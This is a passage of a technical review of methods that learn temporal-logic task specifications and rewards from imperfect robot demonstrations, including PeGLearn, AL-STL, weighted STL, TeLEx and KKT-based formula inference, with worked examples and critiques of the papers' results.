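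At least one of the grid formulas can't have favoured faster demonstrations if the software used it as printed. The paper expresses "reach the goal as fast as possible" as "eventually $t \le T_{\text{goal}}$", where $t$ is the time and $T_{\text{goal}}$ the time allowed. Every demonstration satisfies this by the widest margin at its first step, when $t$ is zero, so they all get the same robustness. The group's 2023 paper uses "always $t < T$", which does favour quick attempts.

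A harder test used a simulation of the MiR100, an industrial robot that drives around factories. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles, with everything in new random positions for each attempt. The researchers trained an agent on a reward designed by experts and recorded 30 demonstrations at different stages of training, 15 of which hit an obstacle or ran out of time. They then trained new agents on the learned reward and on the expert reward, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and D4PG, and tested each agent in 100 trials.

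| Algorithm | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 81% |
| D4PG | 90% | 93% |

The robots did much better than the demonstrations, which succeeded half the time. This is the best evidence in these papers that the approach tolerates a high rate of failed demonstrations. The differences between the rewards could easily be due to chance in 100 trials. None of these comparisons includes a learner that weights every formula equally, so they can't show whether the learned graph helped. Two of the five formulas required the robot to stay within speed limits that match its physical capabilities, which makes them nearly impossible to break.

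In the third test, the researchers checked whether people agreed with the learned order. One of them recorded 15 drives in the CARLA driving simulator, in three groups of five, with a different driving style for each group. The formulas required the driver to keep near the centre of the lane, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The researchers recruited 146 people online, who each watched one group of videos, rated the driver on each formula and ranked the formulas.

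The researchers scored each pair of orders by the share of the three positions on which they differed. PeGLearn's orders differed from the participants' on 47.5 percent of positions, compared with 66 percent for a random order and 72.4 percent for a method that combined two standard machine learning techniques (clustering and a support vector machine). PeGLearn was clearly better than chance, but its orders still differed from the participants' on nearly half the positions, despite the abstract's claim that they "match." The machine learning baseline did worse than random guessing, so outperforming it is weak evidence that PeGLearn works well.

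Some tasks, such as tying a surgical knot, are hard to state in logic. For these, the algorithm can use people's ratings of each demonstration instead of robustness.

### Letting the robot improve on its demonstrators

In these papers the learner computes the reward only once. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) instead uses the robot's own attempts to revise the reward. Its system, AL-STL, learns a reward from a buffer that initially holds the demonstrations, trains a robot on that reward and collects new attempts. If these are better than the contents of the buffer, AL-STL adds them or replaces the old contents with them, and the cycle repeats.

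The system ranks attempts by the sum of their robustness values minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute pairwise differences between those values, where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Subtracting the differences favours attempts with balanced values. For example, attempts with robustness values of (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both total 4, but their differences add up to 6 and 2, so the second attempt is better for any positive $\lambda$.

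The penalty can also favour failure. Puranic and colleagues compare an attempt that violates all three formulas, (−1, −1, −1), with one that satisfies only the second, (−1, 2, −1). Minimising the differences alone would favour the complete failure, which they call undesirable, and they present the combined score as the solution. But the complete failure scores −3 and the other attempt $-6\lambda$, so the combined score still favours the complete failure when $\lambda$ is above one half.

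The AL-STL experiments used four simulated robot-arm tasks with five demonstrations each. A trained agent produced the demonstrations, and not all of them succeeded. The baselines come from other papers.

| Task | Successful demonstrations | Success rate after training | Demonstrations in the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | not stated | over 99% | 50 |
| Move to a surgical needle | not stated | over 99% | 100 |
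| Put a cube in a given place | 4 of 5 | 96% | 16 to 20 |
| Open a door | 3 of 5 | 100% | 16 to 100 |

The robot also found its own solution, dragging the cube when the target was on the table and lifting it only when the target was in the air.

The saving in demonstrations is smaller than it looks. The comparison lists one baseline at 16 demonstrations, but that baseline also learned to open the door, less reliably, with only four. The baselines again had no formulas. AL-STL also needed a lot of practice, with ten million simulated steps for the cube.

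The proof that the system improves with each cycle assumes that the formulas describe the task accurately and that at least one demonstration satisfies all of them. In most of the experiments, the robot's attempts replaced the whole buffer, so the original demonstrations were gone after the first successful cycle. This protects the robot from its teachers' mistakes, but it also removes whatever the teachers knew that the formulas leave out, such as not swinging the arm towards a bystander.

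### Weights inside the formula

Weighted STL applies the weights inside the robustness calculation instead of in a sum afterwards. For "stay away from the obstacle and reach the goal", the score is $\min(w_1\rho_1, w_2\rho_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive. Multiplying by a positive number can't change a sign, so a demonstration that violates the formula always ranks below one that satisfies it. No choice of weights could rank the route that passes 0.7 metres from the obstacle above the straight one, but the weights still determine how the first route compares with the robot that stopped halfway.

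The disadvantage is that some rankings become impossible. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, studied which rankings of a set of signals the weights can produce. In one example, the formula is "$x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 0$" and the four signals have $(x, y)$ values of $(8, \tfrac18)$, $(2, \tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12, 2)$ and $(\tfrac18, 8)$. The weights can make any of the four rank highest, but the signals on each side of it then rank lower the farther they are from it. No choice of weights can therefore represent a user who prefers both the first and last signals to the two in the middle.

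The paper counts 7 reachable rankings out of 24. The correct number seems to be 6, because two of the rankings the paper lists can't occur and it omits one that can. Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", leaves its meaning unchanged but makes all 24 rankings reachable, because each copy has its own weights. Joining the copies by "and" doesn't help. A learner that fits such weights to people's preferences may fail because of how somebody wrote the formula.

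### Repairing demonstrations

A learner can also correct a bad demonstration instead of ranking it low. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) look for the route closest to the recorded one that satisfies the formula and that a simple model of the robot's motion allows. They write the task as a temporal behavior tree, which joins STL formulas with operators such as "do these in sequence" and "achieve at least two of these three". In their tests, an optimisation solver repaired each demonstration in under three seconds. The robot then trains with a reward that rises as it nears any point on a repaired route and falls if it strays too far from every repaired route.

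The 50 demonstrations for each navigation task came from an agent trained without any penalty for hitting obstacles. After training on the repaired versions, a single robot always reached its goal and hit obstacles about as often as one trained on an expert's reward. With two robots, both methods always succeeded, and training on the repaired demonstrations gave a 47 percent lower obstacle penalty than training on the expert's reward.

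These experiments don't compare repair with leaving the bad demonstrations out, using them unrepaired, or applying the group's own ranking method, so it isn't clear how much the repair contributes. Puranic and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't depend on the obstacles' current positions. If the obstacles move, a point on a route repaired for one layout may lie inside an obstacle in another. The group leaves inferring tasks from data for future work.

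## Turning robustness into a probability

Puranic and colleagues compute robustness for formulas that a user has already written. A learner that has to infer the formula could turn this around and calculate how probable the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were aiming for high robustness on each candidate. The natural proposal borrows the exponential form of the maximum-entropy models:

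$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi) \;\propto\; r(\xi)\, e^{\beta\,\rho(\varphi,\,\xi)}$$

Here $r(\xi)$ is the probability that a random mover produces the trace $\xi$, $\rho$ is the robustness of $\xi$, and $\beta$ is a rationality coefficient. A small example shows why this proposal fails and what can fix it. The example's numbers, and every derivation below that isn't credited to a named work, are original to this report.

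### An unknown safety distance

Suppose the task is "always stay at least $c$ metres from the obstacle", and the learner has to infer $c$. The robustness of "always" is the smallest margin along the route, so it equals $m - c$, where $m$ is the closest distance the robot reached. A person gives five demonstrations, with closest distances of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 metres. The person meant to stay at least 1 metre away, so the first demonstration breaks the rule by 10 centimetres.

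The simplest learner adds up the robustness values and picks the $c$ with the highest total. The total is $6.2 - 5c$, which is 1.2 for the intended threshold, 6.2 for a threshold of zero, and 506.2 for a threshold of −100 metres, a rule that no route could break. This learner therefore always picks the loosest formula. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues note in *TeLEx* (2017) that "always $x > -100$" has higher robustness than "always $x > 0$" on any set of traces.

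Probabilities have to add up to one, and the simple learner ignored this. Dividing by the total weight of all traces gives

$$\Pr(\xi \mid c) = \frac{r(\xi)\,e^{\beta(m(\xi) - c)}}{\sum_{\xi'} r(\xi')\,e^{\beta(m(\xi') - c)}} = \frac{r(\xi)\,e^{\beta m(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} r(\xi')\,e^{\beta m(\xi')}}$$

The factor $e^{-\beta c}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Lowering the threshold by a metre raises the robustness of every possible trace by the same amount, which doesn't make the recorded traces any more probable. Every value of $c$ therefore has the same likelihood, and the posterior equals the prior.

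The principle of maximum entropy has the same problem. It yields the exponential form when the only stated fact about the demonstrator is their average robustness, which is $1.24 - c$ in the example. Matching this average requires the model's average closest distance to be 1.24 metres, whatever the value of $c$.

In a longer formula, the cancellation is only partial. If the robot must also reach a goal, the robustness is the smaller of two margins, and $c$ affects which margin is smaller. The learner can then infer something about how the demonstrator traded clearance against the goal, but it still cannot infer where the limit lies.

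A learner could also refit $\beta$ for each $c$ so that the modelled demonstrator obeys the rule at an assumed rate, as the 2018 maximum-entropy model does with its own coefficient. Suppose the closest distances of random routes are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres and the assumed success rate is 0.9. The best threshold is then 0.40 metres, far below the closest distance in any demonstration. Under the exponential model, probability rises so gradually with distance that one route in ten is predicted to come within 40 centimetres, so assuming a 0.9 success rate puts the threshold there.

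### Putting a ceiling on robustness

The exponential form fails because robustness has no ceiling. A rule like "stay a metre away" gives no extra credit to somebody who stays ten metres away. One repair is to pass the robustness through a sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off:

$$\Pr(\xi \mid c) = \frac{r(\xi)\, e^{\lambda\,\sigma(k(m(\xi) - c))}}{Z(c)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

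The constant $k$ sets how sharply the sigmoid rises, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to satisfying the formula. (The function tanh works equally well, since $\sigma(2x) = (1 + \tanh x)/2$.) Lowering $c$ now does little for a recorded route whose sigmoid is already near its maximum, but it raises the scores of many routes that the demonstrator didn't take. This increases $Z(c)$ and lowers the likelihood, which restores the size principle.

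As $k$ grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function that is 0 for a violation and 1 for a success, so the model approaches the Boolean maximum-entropy model with a fixed $\lambda$. The table uses the same random routes as before and $\lambda = 4$, so a full success multiplies a route's weight by about 55.

| Sharpness $k$ (per metre) | Most likely threshold | Likelihood of 1 metre, as a share of the highest |
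|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 m | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.85 m | 0.04 |
| Infinite (Boolean) | 0.90 m | 0.03 |

None of these settings recovers the intended threshold of one metre. The Boolean model puts the threshold at the closest distance in the data because, with five demonstrations, loosening the rule by a few centimetres carries a smaller penalty than counting one demonstration as a failure. The softer versions put it lower still, because with a gentle slope a demonstration must clear the threshold by a wide margin to count as fully satisfying the rule, and a lower threshold widens that margin.

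More data would change the Boolean answer. If one demonstration came within 0.9 metres and all the others stayed at least 1.1 metres away, the model would start to treat the close one as a mistake once it had 21 demonstrations. This number depends heavily on the random mover. If random routes had closest distances spread between 0 and 10 metres, the model would need 184 demonstrations, because moving the threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 metres would exclude a much smaller share of the alternatives. On a finite grid, the dynamics determine the distribution of random routes. For a robot arm or a car, someone has to choose that distribution, and the region and speeds they choose can affect the result as much as the demonstrations do.

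### Rewarding tight formulas

Jha and colleagues fixed the problem without a probability model. Their tool, TeLEx, takes a set of traces and a template, an STL formula with some numbers left blank, and fills in the blanks. The completed formula must hold on every trace and be *tight*, meaning that a tiny change to the numbers would make it fail on at least one.

Minimising the absolute value of robustness looks like an easy way to get a tight formula, but it can return a formula that some trace just barely violates, since −0.01 is as close to zero as 0.01. The absolute value also has a kink at zero, exactly where the optimiser needs a smooth slope. TeLEx instead scores an inequality with margin $\rho$ by

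$$\theta(\rho) = \frac{1}{\rho + e^{-k\rho}} - e^{-\rho}$$

where $k$ again sets the sharpness. The score is negative for a violation, zero at the boundary, climbs to a peak just inside it and then falls towards zero as the margin grows. For time limits that are themselves blank, extra factors favour long intervals after "always" and short ones after "eventually".

For "always", TeLEx takes the score of the lowest-scoring moment, which can be the one farthest from the obstacle because large margins also score badly. Suppose every demonstration in the example starts 2.5 metres from the obstacle and never gets farther away. With $k = 10$, the best threshold is 0.86 metres, where the closest and farthest moments score the same. With $k = 20$ it is 0.88 metres, and it approaches 0.9 as $k$ grows.

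The size principle also leads to this result if the demonstrator never fails. For $c$ up to 0.9, each demonstration is $2/(2-c)$ times as probable as it would be under random moves. For larger $c$ the demonstrations are impossible, so the likelihood peaks at 0.9. TeLEx returns only one number, whereas a Bayesian learner would also give a probability for each range of thresholds. With a uniform prior over thresholds from zero up, it would assign 32 percent to values between 0.8 and 0.9 and 22 percent to values below 0.5.

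Work on inferring constraints for inverse reinforcement learning also assigns zero likelihood to any constraint that a demonstration breaks. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes the reward is known and infers which states or actions are forbidden. Among the constraints that no demonstration breaks, the most likely is the one that leaves the smallest total weight of allowed trajectories. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) finds that constraint by simulating an unconstrained maximum-entropy demonstrator and measuring how often it would break each candidate. The 2019 paper leaves demonstrations that break the rules to future work, because its method needs someone to pick out the successful ones first.

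TeLEx has the same weakness. If the first demonstration had passed 10 centimetres from the obstacle, the learned threshold would be below 0.1, no matter how many others stayed a metre away. Jha and colleagues designed it for traces that a system has produced, all of which count as legal behaviour.

Their experiments show how well this works as a description. In one, two simulated guards on a ten-by-ten grid each move towards the nearest intruder. From 1,000 time steps, TeLEx learned that the guards stay at least 4.998 apart. No one programmed this separation, which follows from the guards' rule and from there being at most two intruders at a time. In another, TeLEx learned from 221 seconds of driving on a road near San Francisco that speed stays at or below 22.01 when the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction. This is nearly the highest speed the driver reached in a turn, and a driver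 with a different commute would have produced a different rule. A tight threshold marks the limit of what the demonstrator did, which is the limit of what they would accept only if they went right up to it.

Because the score is smooth, TeLEx can use its slope to guide the search. On a test signal, with up to 24 blanks to fill, this was 30 to 100 times faster than a search without slopes, which did not finish within an hour with more than 18 blanks. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2019) added a way to build the formula's structure too, by combining simpler formulas step by step.

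Every trace is guaranteed to satisfy the formula only if the optimiser finds a solution with a non-negative score. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) describes an independent trial of TeLEx on 20 trajectories through a corridor, ten passing on each side of an obstacle. The first two templates bounded the position for the whole route. The third split the route into two boxes with an unknown switching time, and none of the 20 trajectories satisfied the resulting formula. The templates suited the task poorly too, because a single box that holds both groups of paths also covers the obstacle between them. Tightness is still used to fill in thresholds, for example in *LOGSAFE* (2024), which checks time-series models trained across many devices.

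### Noise in the signal

A third repair is to model how the recorded signal differs from what the demonstrator intended. Suppose the intended closest distance always obeys the rule and is otherwise spread like the random mover's, and that the recorded distance differs from it by a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. For distances well below 2 metres, the likelihood of a recorded $m$ is

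$$p(m \mid c) \approx \frac{1}{2-c}\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-c}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first factor is the size principle. The second is close to 1 for a comfortable success and falls off gradually for a violation, reaching about 0.16 when the demonstrator misses by one standard deviation.

With an error of 10 centimetres, the most likely threshold in the example is 0.83 metres, which is farther from the intended 1 metre than the Boolean model's 0.9. But 1 metre now has 38 percent of the highest likelihood instead of 3 percent, so a modest prior preference for round numbers would be enough to recover it. Somebody has to supply the size of the error, because the learner can't tell from five closest distances whether 0.9 was a slip of 10 centimetres or a perfectly executed attempt to stay 0.9 metres away.

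The formula above applies the error directly to the closest distance. If each reading has its own error, the lowest reading is likely to be below the true closest distance. A robot that keeps a distance of exactly 1 metre for ten readings, each with an independent error of 10 centimetres, will show a minimum of about 0.85 metres on average. Formulas with several operators nest such minima and maxima, and *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) notes that this makes expected robustness hard to work out analytically.

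Another approach is to bound the error without giving it a probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Baharisangari, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) replaces each recorded signal with a band of possible signals and learns a formula that classifies every signal in the band correctly, with worst-case robustness as the objective. Fahim and colleagues, who work with LTL, require only that at least one trace near each recorded one fits the formula. In the example, with an error of at most 10 centimetres, the strictest possible threshold is 0.8 metres if every signal in the band must satisfy the formula. If one signal is enough, the threshold is 1 metre, which happens to be right because the violation equalled the allowed error.

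### The worst moment and the choice of units

These repairs all still describe each route by its closest distance. Suppose a sensor fault adds a single reading of 0.2 metres to the demonstration that otherwise stayed 1.6 metres away. TeLEx would have to lower the threshold to 0.2 or less. So would the Boolean model with $\lambda = 4$, which makes 0.2 about five times as likely as 0.9. The normal-error model does no better, because an error of seven standard deviations is practically impossible under it.

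In 2016 Lindemann and Dimarogonas proposed a robustness measure for planning that replaces the minimum for "always" with an average over time, which makes it less sensitive to any single reading. It doesn't solve the threshold problem, because the average margin is the average distance minus $c$. The loosest formula still scores highest without normalisation, and $c$ still cancels with normalisation. Jha and colleagues class the measure with standard robustness for this reason. Averaging also hides violations. A route with distances of 2.5, 1.5, 0.2, 1.5 and 2.5 metres has an average margin of 0.64 metres for a threshold of 1 metre, although it comes within 0.2 metres of the obstacle.

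Saturating the robustness at each moment and then averaging gives roughly the share of the time that the robot obeyed the rule. This score depends on $c$ in a useful way, and one faulty reading in fifty lowers it by only 2 percent. A brief collision lowers it just as little, though, so the score suits preferences better than safety rules.

In weighted STL, "always" takes the smallest weighted margin, so a single moment still determines the result and the weights only affect which one. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) extend their method for learning weights from preferences and rankings so that it also learns from demonstrations. The user supplies the formula and its thresholds, and the learner picks the weights, within fixed limits, that maximise the summed weighted robustness of the demonstrations.

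This objective has the same flaw as the loosest threshold. When a demonstration satisfies the formula, raising a weight never lowers the demonstration's weighted robustness. Setting all the weights to the upper limit is therefore always optimal, and this treats every part of the task as equally important. The paper allows for a penalty on the size of the weights, but the penalty would then have much of the influence on the weights that the data should have. The paper's two experiments, a navigation task and an analysis of Formula 1 races, use preferences and rankings, where comparisons between signals prevent the weights from all rising to the limit.

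The choice of units affects the exponential model most. With $\beta = 1$ and distances in metres, the demonstration that stayed 1.6 metres away gets twice the weight of the one that came within 0.9. Recording the same distances in centimetres without changing $\beta$ raises the ratio to $e^{70}$, or about $10^{30}$. With one signal, a learner can rescale $\beta$ to compensate, but a formula about several signals takes the minimum of quantities in different units, so the units also affect which signal determines the robustness. If a robot clears an obstacle by 0.5 metres and is 0.8 metres per second under the speed limit, the distance determines the robustness. If the clearance is recorded as 50 centimetres, the speed determines the robustness instead.

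Normalising the margins first, as Puranic and colleagues do, helps only after someone has decided how large a margin counts as comfortable for each signal. Choosing the sharpness $k$ involves the same decision. Only the Boolean limit avoids this decision, because changing units never changes the sign of a margin.

### Published probability models

Few published methods come close to assigning probabilities to STL formulas given demonstrations, and no work from 2024 to 2026 appears to compute a posterior over STL formulas from unlabelled demonstrations. The recent methods that combine STL with probability either start with a given formula or learn it from labelled examples.

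*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) uses the exponential form, with a density over policies proportional to $e^{\alpha J}$, where $J$ is the policy's expected robustness and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. Because the formula is fixed, the missing information about $c$ does not matter. The density only has to rank policies, and adding a constant to every robustness value leaves the ranking unchanged. Lee, Yoo and Fitch, in *Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis as Probabilistic Inference*, similarly treat planning for a known formula as a search for the most probable plan. Their formulas contain random predicates, which are inequalities whose truth is uncertain. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015) had earlier used random parameters inside STL inequalities for control. Such predicates could naturally hold the noise model above, but both papers use them to choose actions.

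Among methods that do learn the formula, *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) learns from traces labelled $Y = 1$ or $Y = -1$. It multiplies each trace's label by its robustness to get a margin, which is positive when the formula classifies the trace correctly. It then trains the formula to minimise a loss based on this margin.

Such a loss can also define a likelihood. The logistic loss, a common choice, is the negative logarithm of $\sigma(kY\rho)$, the probability of the label given the trace. This probability is normalised over the two labels instead of over all possible traces, so $c$ doesn't cancel and no random mover is needed. In the example, suppose somebody labels the 0.9-metre demonstration as bad and the other four as good. With $k = 10$, the most likely threshold is 0.97 metres, which is closer to the intended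 1 metre than any estimate from unlabelled data except the one that depended on a matching error allowance. Without the bad label, the loosest threshold is again the most likely, because lowering $c$ makes every good label more probable.

*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) also needs labelled signals. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to bound how often a prediction is wrong. This bound applies to the formula's classifications, so it doesn't give the probability that the demonstrator had that formula in mind. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (2024) trains a formula and a robot policy against each other, so that the robot's early attempts can stand in for scarce bad examples. This prevents the formula from becoming trivial, but its strictness depends on what the robot tried.

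The threshold problem also arises in work that doesn't use robustness. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) fits a probabilistic model to demonstrated motions and turns it into a tube that a robot must stay inside. A real robot reproduced the tasks accurately even when disturbed. But a parameter outside the model sets the tube's width, and the paper leaves a systematic way of choosing that parameter to future work.

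Zandonati and colleagues, working outside STL, come closest to a full likelihood. They normalise the probability of a continuous robot motion by comparing it with the motions that a planner proposes for the same task. An STL learner could use sampled motions in the same way. For the safety distance, it would need only the closest distance of each sampled route, so one batch of samples would give the chance rate for every value of $c$.

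## Demonstrators who succeed but inefficiently

People seldom take a detour for no reason, so a detour on the way to a goal is a clue to the rules they are following. The Boolean maximum-entropy models, including Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's causal model, make little use of this clue because they do not penalize longer routes.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, start from the reverse assumption. Every demonstration satisfies the formula, and the demonstrator also tries to keep some cost low, such as path length, without quite managing it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, add more theory and a test on a real robot arm. In their model the demonstrator solves

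$$\min_{\xi}\; c(\xi, \theta_c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi \models \varphi(\theta_s, \theta_p)$$

along with known constraints such as the robot's dynamics, its start and its goal. Here $\theta_s$ is the structure of the formula, $\theta_p$ describes the regions it refers to, and $\theta_c$ holds the unknown weights in the cost. The learner has to recover all three. It needs no labelling function, because it works out for itself where the regions are, although somebody has to tell it how many there are. It also needs no bad examples. Chou and colleagues point out that asking for them can be unsafe when a bad example means dropping something fragile.

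### Finding a region from a bend

Suppose a robot must drive from (0, 0) to (10, 0), with coordinates in metres, without crossing a rug. The rug covers the stretch from 4 to 6 metres along the direct line, reaching 3 metres above the line and a long way below it. The direct line is 10 metres long, but the shortest permitted route passes through the rug's upper corners, (4, 3) and (6, 3), and is 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 metres long. The learner is given the 12-metre route but no information about the rug.

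It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for whether a small change could lower a cost without breaking a constraint. Write each requirement on a recorded point $x_t$ as $g_i(x_t) \le 0$. Leaving out the dynamics, the conditions are

$$\nabla_{x_t} c + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x_t) = 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\, g_i(x_t) = 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly a requirement constrains the route. The last condition allows $\lambda_i$ to be positive only where the route satisfies that requirement with no margin.

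The route behaves like a stretched string. On a straight section, the pulls from the two neighbouring points cancel, so no edge is needed to explain the route there. At (4, 3), the pull towards the start is (−0.8, −0.6) and the pull towards the next corner is (1, 0). They add up to (0.2, −0.6), so moving this point right and down would shorten the route. Since the demonstrator didn't move it, two edges must be holding it, a vertical one at 4 metres with a multiplier of 0.2 and a horizontal one at 3 metres with a multiplier of 0.6. The bend at (6, 3) gives a vertical edge at 6 metres in the same way.

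A region that the robot has to visit can also cause a bend. The first bend would fit such a region with its lower right corner at (4, 3), and the second would fit one with its lower left corner at (6, 3). One box can't have both corners, so if the learner knows there is only one region, avoidance is the only explanation that fits both bends.

TeLEx, a tool by Jha and colleagues that searches for tight formulas, uses less information. The route touches the corners of a box that runs from 2 to 8 metres along the line and has its top at 1.5 metres, so the box fits the route as tightly as the rug does. The KKT conditions rule out the box because the route is straight where it touches those corners.

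### Looking for a cheaper route

The bends don't determine the rug's lower edge. A strip one centimetre thick, from (4, 3) to (6, 3), would also satisfy the KKT conditions. But the demonstrator could then have driven below the strip, and the second half of the method uses this fact.

The search alternates between proposing a formula and trying to refute it:

1. A solver finds a formula of the current size, together with regions, such that every demonstration satisfies the formula and meets the KKT conditions.
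2. For each demonstration, a planner looks for a route with the same start and goal that satisfies the proposed formula at a lower cost.
3. If it finds one, the proposal is wrong, since the demonstrator would have had a cheaper way to do the task. The cheaper route becomes an example that later proposals have to reject.
4. When no formula of this size is left, the solver may use one more symbol.

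The search stops when the planner cannot find a more efficient route for any demonstration. In the rug example, the search rejects the empty rule and the thin strip because both allow the 10-metre route.

A learner that accounts for route length gets evidence for an ordering rule when the demonstrator takes a longer route to follow it. Suppose the task is to visit region 1 and then region 2. If region 1 is closer to the start, the shortest route through both already has the right order, so the demonstration is not evidence that the order matters. The learner needs a second demonstration, from a start where visiting region 2 first would be shorter, to establish the rule. Shah and colleagues' likelihood, which counts clauses, would instead double the odds of the ordering after the first demonstration. A habit like putting the fork down before the spoon would mislead the learner that accounts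 for route length only if it made the route longer.

Chou and colleagues also use a faster test, *spec-optimality*, to discard bad proposals before planning. It checks whether the route is longer because it touches a region that the formula doesn't require. For example, the test rejects "visit A or visit B" if the demonstrator bends the route to visit both, because one of the visits was unnecessary. They prove that a perfectly efficient demonstration always passes this test for the true formula. The proof doesn't cover inefficient demonstrations, and one needless visit could make the test discard the true formula.

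### A bound on inefficiency

Real demonstrators fall short of the optimum, so the method assumes that each demonstration's cost is at most $1 + \delta$ times the minimum. It can then reject a formula only if the planner finds a route with cost below $c(\xi)/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the limit for the 12-metre route is 10.9 metres. The direct line still refutes the empty rule, but the test constrains the rug's lower edge less. The rug must now extend at least 2 metres below the direct line, instead of the 3 metres required with no tolerance.

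When $\delta$ reaches 0.2, the detour is no longer evidence that the rug must be avoided, because an inefficient demonstrator who was free to cross it might also have driven 12 metres.

For an imperfect demonstration, $\delta$ must be neither too small nor too large. Suppose the robot swings half a metre too high over the rug and drives 12.6 metres. If the learner knows the rug's outline, the method keeps the right rule only if $\delta$ is at least 0.05 and rejects the empty rule only if $\delta$ is below 0.26. Chou and colleagues explain that such a wide range is typical because many formulas have the same optimal cost, so there are only a few distinct costs to tell apart.

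To estimate $\delta$, they suggest having the demonstrator repeat the task and fitting a Weibull distribution to the costs. They use the distribution's lower limit as an estimate of the optimal cost, and $\delta$ is the relative gap between this limit and the lowest observed cost. They recommend increasing the estimate of $\delta$ because a value that is too low can eliminate the true formula. The higher-cost runs need only satisfy the formula. The method treats the runs as independent, and the fitted limit estimates the lowest cost this demonstrator would achieve, which may be well above the true optimum.

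An inefficient route may not satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, so the solver minimises the total error instead of requiring it to be zero. This tolerates small, irregular deviations but can't correct for a demonstrator who consistently leaves extra clearance. If the learner doesn't know the rug's outline, the route that swings half a metre too high fits the conditions perfectly for a rug that is half a metre taller, so the learner infers the larger rug, whatever the value of $\delta$. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of regions are more sensitive to inefficiency than estimates of the formula's structure.

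### Guarantees and robot tests

Chou and colleagues prove, under assumptions they call mild, that the search returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. This needn't be the true formula, since several formulas can have the same optimal cost. The result also relies on a planner that finds a lower-cost route whenever there is one. Their own planner doesn't guarantee this, because it plans with a simplified model of the robot's motion and then refines the result with a local optimiser. If it misses a lower-cost route, the search can accept a formula that is too loose.

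If the cost function is unknown, the search may go through infinitely many candidate costs without finishing. Searching for long formulas is also slow. A faster version fixes the supply of symbols in advance, but this makes it harder to find the shortest formula.

When the formula structure is known, the learner can also determine which points must lie inside or outside a region. To test whether a point must lie outside, it adds the constraint that the point lies inside and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, the point must lie outside. The reverse test identifies points that must lie inside. In the example, the point (2, 1) must lie outside the rug, because the bends put the rug's left edge at 4 metres. This guarantee assumes that the demonstration is locally optimal, so it does not hold for the route that swings too high.

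The experiments used multi-stage tasks on a simulated seven-joint arm and a simulated quadrotor. On a real Kuka arm, the task was to put soup in an open box and deliver it without tilting, then deliver a box of crackers elsewhere. The method could learn one formula from demonstrations in different layouts, since the order of the steps stays the same when the regions move. According to the abstract, it outperformed other learners that use only positive examples. Chou and colleagues name TeLEx, by Jha and colleagues, as the method most similar to theirs. But TeLEx receives only traces and a template, while Chou and colleagues' method also receives the robot's dynamics and a family of cost functions, so better results may come as much from that extra information as from the search.

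### One demonstration that breaks the assumptions

The method's solver requires every demonstration to satisfy the formula, so a single failed demonstration that crosses the rug eliminates the rule against crossing it.

The consequences are worse if another demonstration with the same start and goal takes a 12-metre detour. Every proposal must accept the direct 10-metre route because it was also demonstrated. That route is a shorter way to do the same task, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the planner rejects every proposal. The published loop doesn't limit formula size, so it would run forever. With $\delta$ at 0.2 or above, the two demonstrations no longer conflict, and the search can return the empty rule.

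A demonstration that satisfies the task but exceeds the bound causes a different error. Suppose the learner knows the rug's outline, and the robot drives 14 metres when $\delta$ is 0.1. The limit is then 12.7 metres, but the best route under the correct rule is only 12 metres, so the learner rejects that rule and moves on to longer formulas that would justify the extra distance. If the learner doesn't know the outline, and the robot went over the top in straight lines, the learner instead infers a rug about 1.5 metres too tall.

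### Combining success and cost in a likelihood

Chou and colleagues' method has no prior, likelihood or posterior. A formula is either consistent with the demonstrations or not, and the method chooses the shortest consistent one. At $\delta = 0.25$, a 12-metre detour is consistent with the empty rule, so even a hundred such detours don't count against it. In a probabilistic model, the weak evidence from each detour would add up.

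*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has such a model for forbidden states, actions or features. Written with a cost instead of a reward, it is

$$\Pr(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \xi \text{ obeys } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

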